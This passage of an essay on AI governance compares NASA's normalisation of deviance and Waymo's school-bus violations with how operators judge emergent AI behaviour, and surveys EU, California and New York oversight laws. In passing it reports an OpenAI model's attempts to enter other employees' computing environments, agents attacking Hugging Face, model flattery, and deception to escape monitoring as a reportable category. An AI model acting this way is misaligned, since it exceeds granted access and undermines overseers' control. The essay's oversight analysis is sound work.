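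The Board compared NASA's record of experience to an elastic waistband, which stretched to hold larger and larger departures from the design. An AI operator that keeps updating its baseline to match the system's recent behaviour can likewise come to accept growing departures from how the system first behaved.

### The O-rings before Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. On some early flights hot gas eroded them, which the design did not allow for. Engineers and managers decided that the joint could tolerate some erosion because a second ring backed up the first, and the shuttles kept returning safely.

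In January 1985, after three unusually cold nights on the launch pad, gas got past the first ring and reached the second. Engineers saw that they needed data on how cold affected the seals, but collecting it had low priority because the second ring was undamaged and such cold seemed unlikely to recur.

A year later, the forecast for Challenger's launch was colder than any in NASA's experience. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay, but years of accepting erosion had left them without the test results they needed to quantify the danger and support their case. After NASA managers challenged them, Thiokol's managers held a separate discussion in which the engineers had no vote, then withdrew the recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

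The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, refused to take reassurance from earlier flights. "Erosion was not something from which safety can be inferred," he wrote.

### Why did nobody intervene?

In *System Effects*, Vaughan points out that everyone at NASA knew about both problems, and she examines how people interpreted what they knew. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by flights with less or none. Others seemed weak, because the circumstances were so unusual that people did not expect them to recur. Once damage became routine, people took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

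Money and deadlines made these interpretations attractive. NASA would stop flying to repair an obvious threat, such as a cracked fuel duct, but was reluctant to stop for a long study of an ambiguous one. In 2002 it planned to launch a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, which required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Some senior managers told the Board there was no undue pressure, but many of their staff disagreed, and the Board found that the evidence supported the staff.

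NASA held a formal review before every launch, but the senior people who conducted it relied on the project teams' analysis. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy". The reviewers could question a team's reasoning, but had little independent information to challenge it with.

The Board's report supports Vaughan's theory but doesn't independently confirm it, because NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) says that she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. The records of NASA's decisions are better evidence, but they come from two disasters, so they don't show how often organisations accept an anomaly and never suffer for it.

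### The case for the managers

The space shuttle was an experimental vehicle that produced many anomalies on every mission, and NASA could not have stopped for all of them. It did ground the fleet, sometimes for months, over faults that could clearly lead to the loss of a shuttle. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA's shuttle budget had lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade. By the time Columbia was lost, NASA had flown 87 missions since Challenger without losing another shuttle.

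The managers could also have cited a serious risk estimate. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback put the chance of losing an orbiter through tile failure at about one in 1,000 per mission, and attributed about 40 per cent of that risk to debris. On those figures, debris would destroy an orbiter about once in 2,500 missions. A manager with a limited budget could reasonably have decided to address other dangers first.

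The Board accepted much of this defence. It agreed that each decision had seemed correct on its own, and that Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette was possible only in hindsight, because a person playing roulette knows the danger. But it said NASA had not done the work needed to justify its confidence. Nobody had properly analysed the trend in foam loss, and the agency's problem database included only the foam strikes that somebody had labelled anomalies. The 1990 estimate did not make up for this, because it covered tiles rather than the carbon panels on the wing.

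I think the Board's answer is most convincing where the work NASA didn't do would have been cheap. A tight budget might explain why NASA did not redesign the tank, but not why it declined to look for damage. In 1988 mission control asked the crew of Atlantis to inspect the orbiter with a camera on its robotic arm. Columbia had no arm on its last flight, so engineers asked for military images of the wing, but managers refused the request.

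### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Normalisation of deviance requires a standard to deviate from. OpenAI's early judgement that its goblins were not alarming is a poor example, because no rule limited goblins. A closer parallel is the attempts by its long-running model to enter other employees' computing environments, which OpenAI rated low in severity. The attempts did little damage partly because they failed, much as the missing tile did little damage because of the plate beneath it.

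Normalisation takes repeated acceptance, so one lenient rating doesn't amount to it. OpenAI had also paused the model over its earlier behaviour, whereas NASA kept flying after the foam loss of October 2002. It would be more worrying if staff came to expect such attempts and cited earlier harmless ones as a reason not to investigate.

An AI operator can run the same model on the same task thousands of times and deliberately vary the conditions, whereas NASA had only 113 flights to learn from. The operator therefore has less excuse for relying on an uneventful past. However, a model may behave differently if it detects a test, and the test may omit whatever caused the behaviour in real use.

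An operator can also restore an earlier version of its system, an option NASA did not have once Columbia had launched. It is therefore reasonable to tolerate more uncertainty about a verbal habit than about damage to a spacecraft. But restoring an earlier version cannot retrieve a file that an agent has published or undo its attack on another company, so being able to do so is a weak reason to tolerate such actions.

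Developers replace AI models within months, so staff have less time to get used to one version's faults. But much of the record they accumulate soon concerns a version that is no longer in use. The claim on NASA's slides that nothing had changed would be false for most AI systems after a year. Staff may still be as relaxed about the new model as they were about the old one, even though the evidence that reassured them no longer applies.

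### Who may grant an exception?

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent Technical Engineering Authority. Only this authority could waive technical requirements or decide what counted as an anomaly, and it would independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Had it existed in October 2002, the authority would have made the choice between "anomaly" and "action" instead of managers who had a launch date to meet.

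NASA had tried a weaker remedy before. The commission on Challenger had asked for a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA set up the office without that authority, and the shuttle's safety staff still got most of their funding from the shuttle programme, whose managers they might need to stop.

The Board's models for the new authority included the US Navy's reactor programme and the Aerospace Corporation. The Navy programme keeps technical decisions separate from programme management and had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. Launches it checked failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector. The organisations also differed in their equipment, budgets and missions, so independence may explain only part of the gap.

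An independent authority also has to review the waivers it grants. NASA listed 4,222 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the orbiter and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than 36 per cent of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. If each waiver had had an expiry date, someone would have had to decide whether to renew it.

An AI company could give similar powers to a group whose budget and pay do not depend on a product's release. The group would decide whether a departure from a written limit was an incident and how long the behaviour could continue. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks these powers because the company's leadership can reject its recommendations.

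### Who has to prove what?

While Columbia was in orbit, managers asked engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for images of the wing, but the engineers needed those images to find out whether the wing was damaged. The Board concluded that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof", because an organisation that runs dangerous operations should have to show that its operations are safe. It suggested that a manager could have said, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed."

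The burden of proof matters most when there isn't yet enough evidence to show whether a behaviour is safe or dangerous. Suppose an operator's agents open files unrelated to their task in one session out of 10,000. No harm has followed, and after a week engineers still can't explain the behaviour. The agents keep their access if the engineers have to prove danger, but lose access to those files if the product team first has to show that it is safe to continue.

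Nobody can prove that a system is perfectly safe, so the authority should say beforehand what evidence would be enough. For example, it might require software that blocks access to unrelated files, and 30,000 varied test sessions in which the agents never try to open those files. If the agents still made such attempts at the old rate, 30,000 sessions without one would happen only about one time in twenty.

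Applying this rule to every quirk would stop most useful work. An operator can reserve it for behaviour that breaks a written limit or has effects the operator cannot undo, and keep counting the other quirks. OpenAI's 30-minute rule already puts the burden on those who want to continue after a serious alarm. The shuttle's history is a reason to do the same for slower decisions, such as whether to let a minor breach continue for another month.

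## Who outside the company can decide that a behaviour is unacceptable?

An operator that makes its own staff prove a behaviour safe is still judging its own system. Other people affected by the behaviour may judge it differently. Such a dispute began in Austin, Texas, in autumn 2025 over Waymo's driverless taxis, which repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, develops and operates the cars.

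### Waymo and the school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged sign on the side of the bus, is extended. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had designed its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path while the stop arm was still extended.

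The first event that Waymo traced to this cause happened on 22 September. That day in Atlanta, a Waymo car drove around the front of a stopped bus, close to children getting off. News coverage of the Atlanta incident led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to open an investigation on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), similar earlier incidents were likely, partly because the cars were covering about two million miles a week.

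FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the Atlanta case also prompted Austin's school district to check footage from its own buses, whose drivers had reported nothing. By 20 November the district had found 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when it drove past.

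The district gave these figures in a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). The district demanded that the company stop running its cars from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had made deeper software changes and could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient and had made the cars better than human drivers at this task.

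Waymo had changed the software by then. Its engineers found the cause in October, its Field Safety Committee approved an urgent update on 30 October, and every affected car had the update by 17 November. A week later Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo had stopped operating during the hours the district requested and whether it would file a recall. On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board decided to file one. The recall formally recorded a defect that Waymo said it had already repaired, so none of the 3,067 cars it covered were taken off the road.

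### Did the repair work?

Five of the 19 violations happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that updates were in place. They are weak evidence that the repair failed, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. Violations after that date are more informative. The district's total reached 24 by mid-January, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the last four to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

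The tally therefore rose by five in roughly five school weeks, excluding holidays, which showed that the problem had not gone away. At the earlier rate it would have risen by seven or eight. Even if the update had changed nothing, a rise of five or fewer would happen by chance about one time in four, so Austin's figures could not show by January whether the cars had improved.

The violation on 12 January had a different cause. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus, then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Four human drivers had already passed the bus while the Waymo car was waiting, and the driver behind it followed it past. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the preliminary findings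 of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first evaluation and opened a recall query into 2,895 cars to determine whether the repair was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times, 2026).

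Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened between November 2025 and March 2026. Several months of school without a citation would be good evidence of improvement if cameras and police were still checking as carefully. But NHTSA counts incidents whether or not anyone issued a citation, and it has kept its total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The recall query is not a finding that the repair failed. The NTSB's investigation is still open, and no one has reported a collision in any of the school-bus incidents.

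### How far was the behaviour emergent?

The defect that Waymo recalled closely fits the definition. Nobody had specified that a car should pass a stopped school bus. The path-clearing feature and the new prediction method each had a sensible purpose, and the feature had not caused this behaviour until the two were combined. Rushby described this kind of interaction, in which engineers check each part but not the combination. Unlike the goblins, the behaviour was also a fault, because the law already prohibited it.

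The defect doesn't explain every incident. Waymo linked only 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations going back to May of that year, so at least one happened months before the August release. Waymo's engineers found the defect while investigating an increase in such events, which implies that some had happened before. The remote assistant's mistake is a third kind of case, an ordinary human error in a system that depended on one person's answer.

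NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) defines the behaviour by what a car does, including passing a school bus at any time while the bus's stop arm is extended. This definition covers incidents caused by a software defect, a remote assistant's mistake or something not yet identified, so NHTSA could investigate before establishing the cause. An operator that counts only incidents with a known cause can report that it has repaired the defect even if its cars still pass school buses when they shouldn't.

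### Three standards for one behaviour

Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people illegally pass school buses, and the company maintains that its cars do better than human drivers. This is plausible, since Austin's school district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds by January, and only 24 went to Waymo.

The district judged the cars against the law and against drivers who learn from a penalty. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said about 98 per cent of those who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. Waymo received two dozen violations. But Waymo's fleet meets far more buses than one driver does, so its total would be higher than a single person's even if each car drove more carefully than people do.

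To compare Waymo's cars fairly with human drivers, we need to know how often each encountered a stopped bus. For example, 24 illegal passes would be a rate of 0.6 per cent if Waymo's cars had met 4,000 stopped buses in Austin, but 0.06 per cent if they had met 40,000. NHTSA asked Waymo for each car's encounters, but that data isn't public, and the district didn't have it when it had to decide what to demand.

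Even a good comparison wouldn't settle whether the behaviour is acceptable. A city may reasonably expect a company that can update 3,000 cars at once to do better than the average driver. It might also accept an occasional violation if the cars prevent many injuries elsewhere. NHTSA applied a third standard by asking whether a defect creates an unreasonable risk and whether the company has remedied it. The three parties disagreed without misreading the facts.

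### The right to be told and the right to stop

The school district could send citations, publish its videos and threaten to sue, but it could not take the cars off the road. According to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026), the NTSB can only make recommendations, although companies usually adopt them. NHTSA can require companies to provide information, and it asked Waymo for video of each incident, an explanation of each car's decisions and a list of relevant design changes since March 2020. If Waymo failed to answer, it could face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. NHTSA can also seek a new or wider recall if it finds the first one inadequate.

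The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) can now stop the cars directly. A 2025 state law lets it issue, restrict and revoke authorisations for commercial driverless vehicles (TxDMV, *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*). Operators must be able to comply with all traffic laws. But the department announced the start of enforcement only in June 2026, months after the district made its demand (TxDMV, *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements*, 2026).

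California used such a power on 11 November 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways after they repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars over this problem in June, but new incidents occurred in November. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This puts the burden of proof on Waymo, unlike in Austin, where the cars kept running while other people collected evidence against them.

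### Powers over general-purpose AI

The European Union has the broadest legal power to stop a general-purpose model. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose effects could do serious harm across the EU. These developers must assess and reduce such risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93 it can also tell a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that disobeys up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

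The Commission does not, however, set the acceptable level of risk. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, leaves this first to the companies. Each company writes its own criteria for accepting a systemic risk, justifies them to the AI Office, and goes ahead with a model only if it judges that the risks meet those criteria with a margin for error. The AI Office can challenge a weak criterion but has no official figure to compare it with, so limits can differ between companies, as they can under NIST's guidance.

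The Code also sets deadlines for a first incident report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved, so poor monitoring can delay the deadline. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents on 20 July 2026, so a five-day deadline would have allowed it to wait until 25 July, two weeks after the attack began.

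California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires large developers to disclose information. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not authorise the state to halt a model because of how it behaves.

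SB 53 covers one emergent behaviour even if it has not hurt anyone. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But the developer judges whether the risk is materially higher. A company that rated its model's attempts to enter other computing environments as low-severity, as OpenAI did, might well decide that it had nothing to report.

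New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version follows California's approach and dropped this prohibition, so New York can require incident reports but can't block a release on those grounds.

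| Arrangement | What outsiders learn | Can an outsider stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, documents and results of the Commission's own tests | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw it |
| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks; critical incidents within 15 days | No, but the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Published frameworks; incidents within 72 hours | No, but the state can seek fines |
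| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the company lets them see | Only if the company agrees |
| White House accord | Whatever the company shows its auditor | No, the accord is voluntary |

All three laws concern severe harm. None would have required a report about goblins, or about ordinary flattery unless it led to serious injury. This limit is sensible because an agency could not read a report on every quirk. But as a result, usually only the company judges a behaviour in its early stages, when it is easiest to stop.

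### Evaluators on the inside

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

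Embedded evaluators could address a weakness in reporting laws, which is that a regulator that receives a company's summary may never learn what the company left out. An evaluator with access to the logs could check how many incidents there were, how staff graded them and which alarms they dismissed. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research reported at OpenAI might otherwise have stayed private, though outsiders still had to rely on the company's own account of the repairs.

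A company that promises to admit outside evaluators can still overrule their advice, restrict what they see or end the arrangement. Evaluators who hope to be invited back also have a reason to soften their criticism. They would be more independent if the company could not dismiss them for an unwelcome finding and if they could report it to a regulator without the company's permission.

The White House accord of 29 September relies on the same kind of promise. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company that breaks the accord faces embarrassment but no legal penalty. An auditor can establish whether a company followed its own rules, but a company with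 lenient rules could pass easily.

### When users want the behaviour back

Users are outsiders too, and they sometimes object to the withdrawal of a model rather than to its behaviour. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT‑5 and removed GPT‑4o from the choices in ChatGPT. The company had reversed a flattering update to GPT‑4o in April. Many users protested that they had lost a warmer, more familiar assistant, and some described it as a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT‑4o for paying subscribers.

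The protesters had a fair complaint. People had built working routines around GPT‑4o, and OpenAI withdrew it with almost no notice. Only those users could say how much the loss affected them, and their protest was good evidence that the sudden withdrawal was harmful.

User protests against the withdrawal of GPT‑4o were poor evidence that its behaviour was acceptable. The people who protested were those who liked the model most, and some may have liked it because it agreed with them. If a behaviour makes people dependent, demand for it will grow along with the harm. In November 2025 seven lawsuits in California alleged that GPT‑4o had contributed to suicides or delusions. If the allegations are true, the people harmed are unlikely to have asked OpenAI for a less agreeable model.

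OpenAI retired GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its notice two weeks earlier, the company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that it had used their feedback to let users adjust the warmth of newer models. The 0.1 per cent figure is hard to interpret, because GPT‑4o was no longer the default and people had to pay to use it. In a service with 100 million daily users, 0.1 per cent would be 100,000 people.

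OpenAI cited the model's popularity as a reason to bring it back and later its unpopularity as a reason to retire it. Neither figure could show whether the model's warmth did more good than harm. To find out, OpenAI would have needed to track what happened to heavy users, including those who stopped, and compare them with similar people who used a different model. Popularity is a better guide when users can easily recognise a bad result and it harms nobody else, as with a choice of greeting.

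### Who should decide?

One argument for letting the operator decide is that it can act faster than a regulator. Waymo's engineers found the cause of the school-bus defect and updated every affected car within eight weeks of the first known event. NHTSA kept its first evaluation open for more than a year. An operator also has detailed logs, can test a repair in simulation, and understands what else a change might break. A regulator could make the cars less safe by ordering the wrong change.

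But Waymo did not have all the evidence. The news media brought the Atlanta incident to NHTSA's attention, and the school district found its 19 violations on its own cameras. Waymo also earns money from rides at the times the district wanted the cars to stop, while children at bus stops bear some of the risk and get none of the benefit. In May 2026 the company did suspend service in Texas and Georgia because its cars were driving into flooded streets, which endangered its own passengers and cars. These two decisions are what one would expect of an operator that weighs its own losses more heavily than other people's, but they can't establish a motive, since the flooded roads may have been more dangerous.

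The affected party has biases as well. The district would have lost little if Waymo had stopped operating for more than eight hours every school day, but passengers would have had to find other transport. If Waymo is right that its cars pass buses less often than human drivers do, replacing them with human drivers during those hours would have increased violations. The district also asked for a guarantee, which no vehicle operator can honestly give.

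A public body could set the limit and let the operator choose how to meet it. For example, a regulator could set a maximum rate of illegal passes per 10,000 encounters with stopped buses, and require the operator to report both its illegal passes and its encounters. Waymo would remain free to change its software, routes or remote assistance. But someone has to imagine a behaviour before setting a limit on it, and for a chatbot there may be no agreed measure of harm. People can also come to see a limit as permission for the behaviour up to that level.

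Another possibility is to let affected people trigger a short, narrow pause. With that right, the Austin district might have been able to keep the cars off streets with bus stops for two weeks while a state agency reviewed the videos. The pause would end automatically unless the agency extended it. Companies would reasonably object that rivals or political opponents could misuse the right, and that a city with many school districts, hospitals and fire departments could face constant pauses. The right would also be hard to apply to ChatGPT, because no body like a school board represents its users and bystanders.

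California's method, in which a regulator stops the behaviour and the operator has to justify resuming it, suits harm that repeats after an attempted repair. It can be overcautious, because people blame regulators for accidents they allowed but rarely for benefits they delayed. It might also discourage honest reporting, since a company that discloses an incident gives the regulator grounds to suspend it. A regulator could reduce this problem by penalising concealment much more heavily than promptly reported incidents, and by stating in advance what evidence would end a suspension.

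A fourth option is to give embedded evaluators the powers of the independent technical authority that investigators recommended for NASA, including the final decision on whether a breach of a written limit may continue. They would have access to the operator's data but no stake in a release. But few people can evaluate the most advanced models, many of them have worked for the companies or hope to, and evaluators who make decisions every week may come to share the assumptions of the staff around them. A public body could choose the evaluators, pay them from a levy on developers, and rotate them between companies, though newcomers would take longer to understand each system.

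These arrangements can coexist if the authority to decide depends on who would bear the harm and whether anyone could undo it. The operator could decide alone about a verbal tic, and let users choose in matters that affect only them. Someone outside the company should be able to stop a behaviour that endangers people who never agreed to use the system, or that has effects a rollback can't reverse. The hard cases are behaviours that move from one group to the other. At present the operator is usually the one who notices the move, so outsiders need a right to be told about repeated minor breaches as well as disasters.
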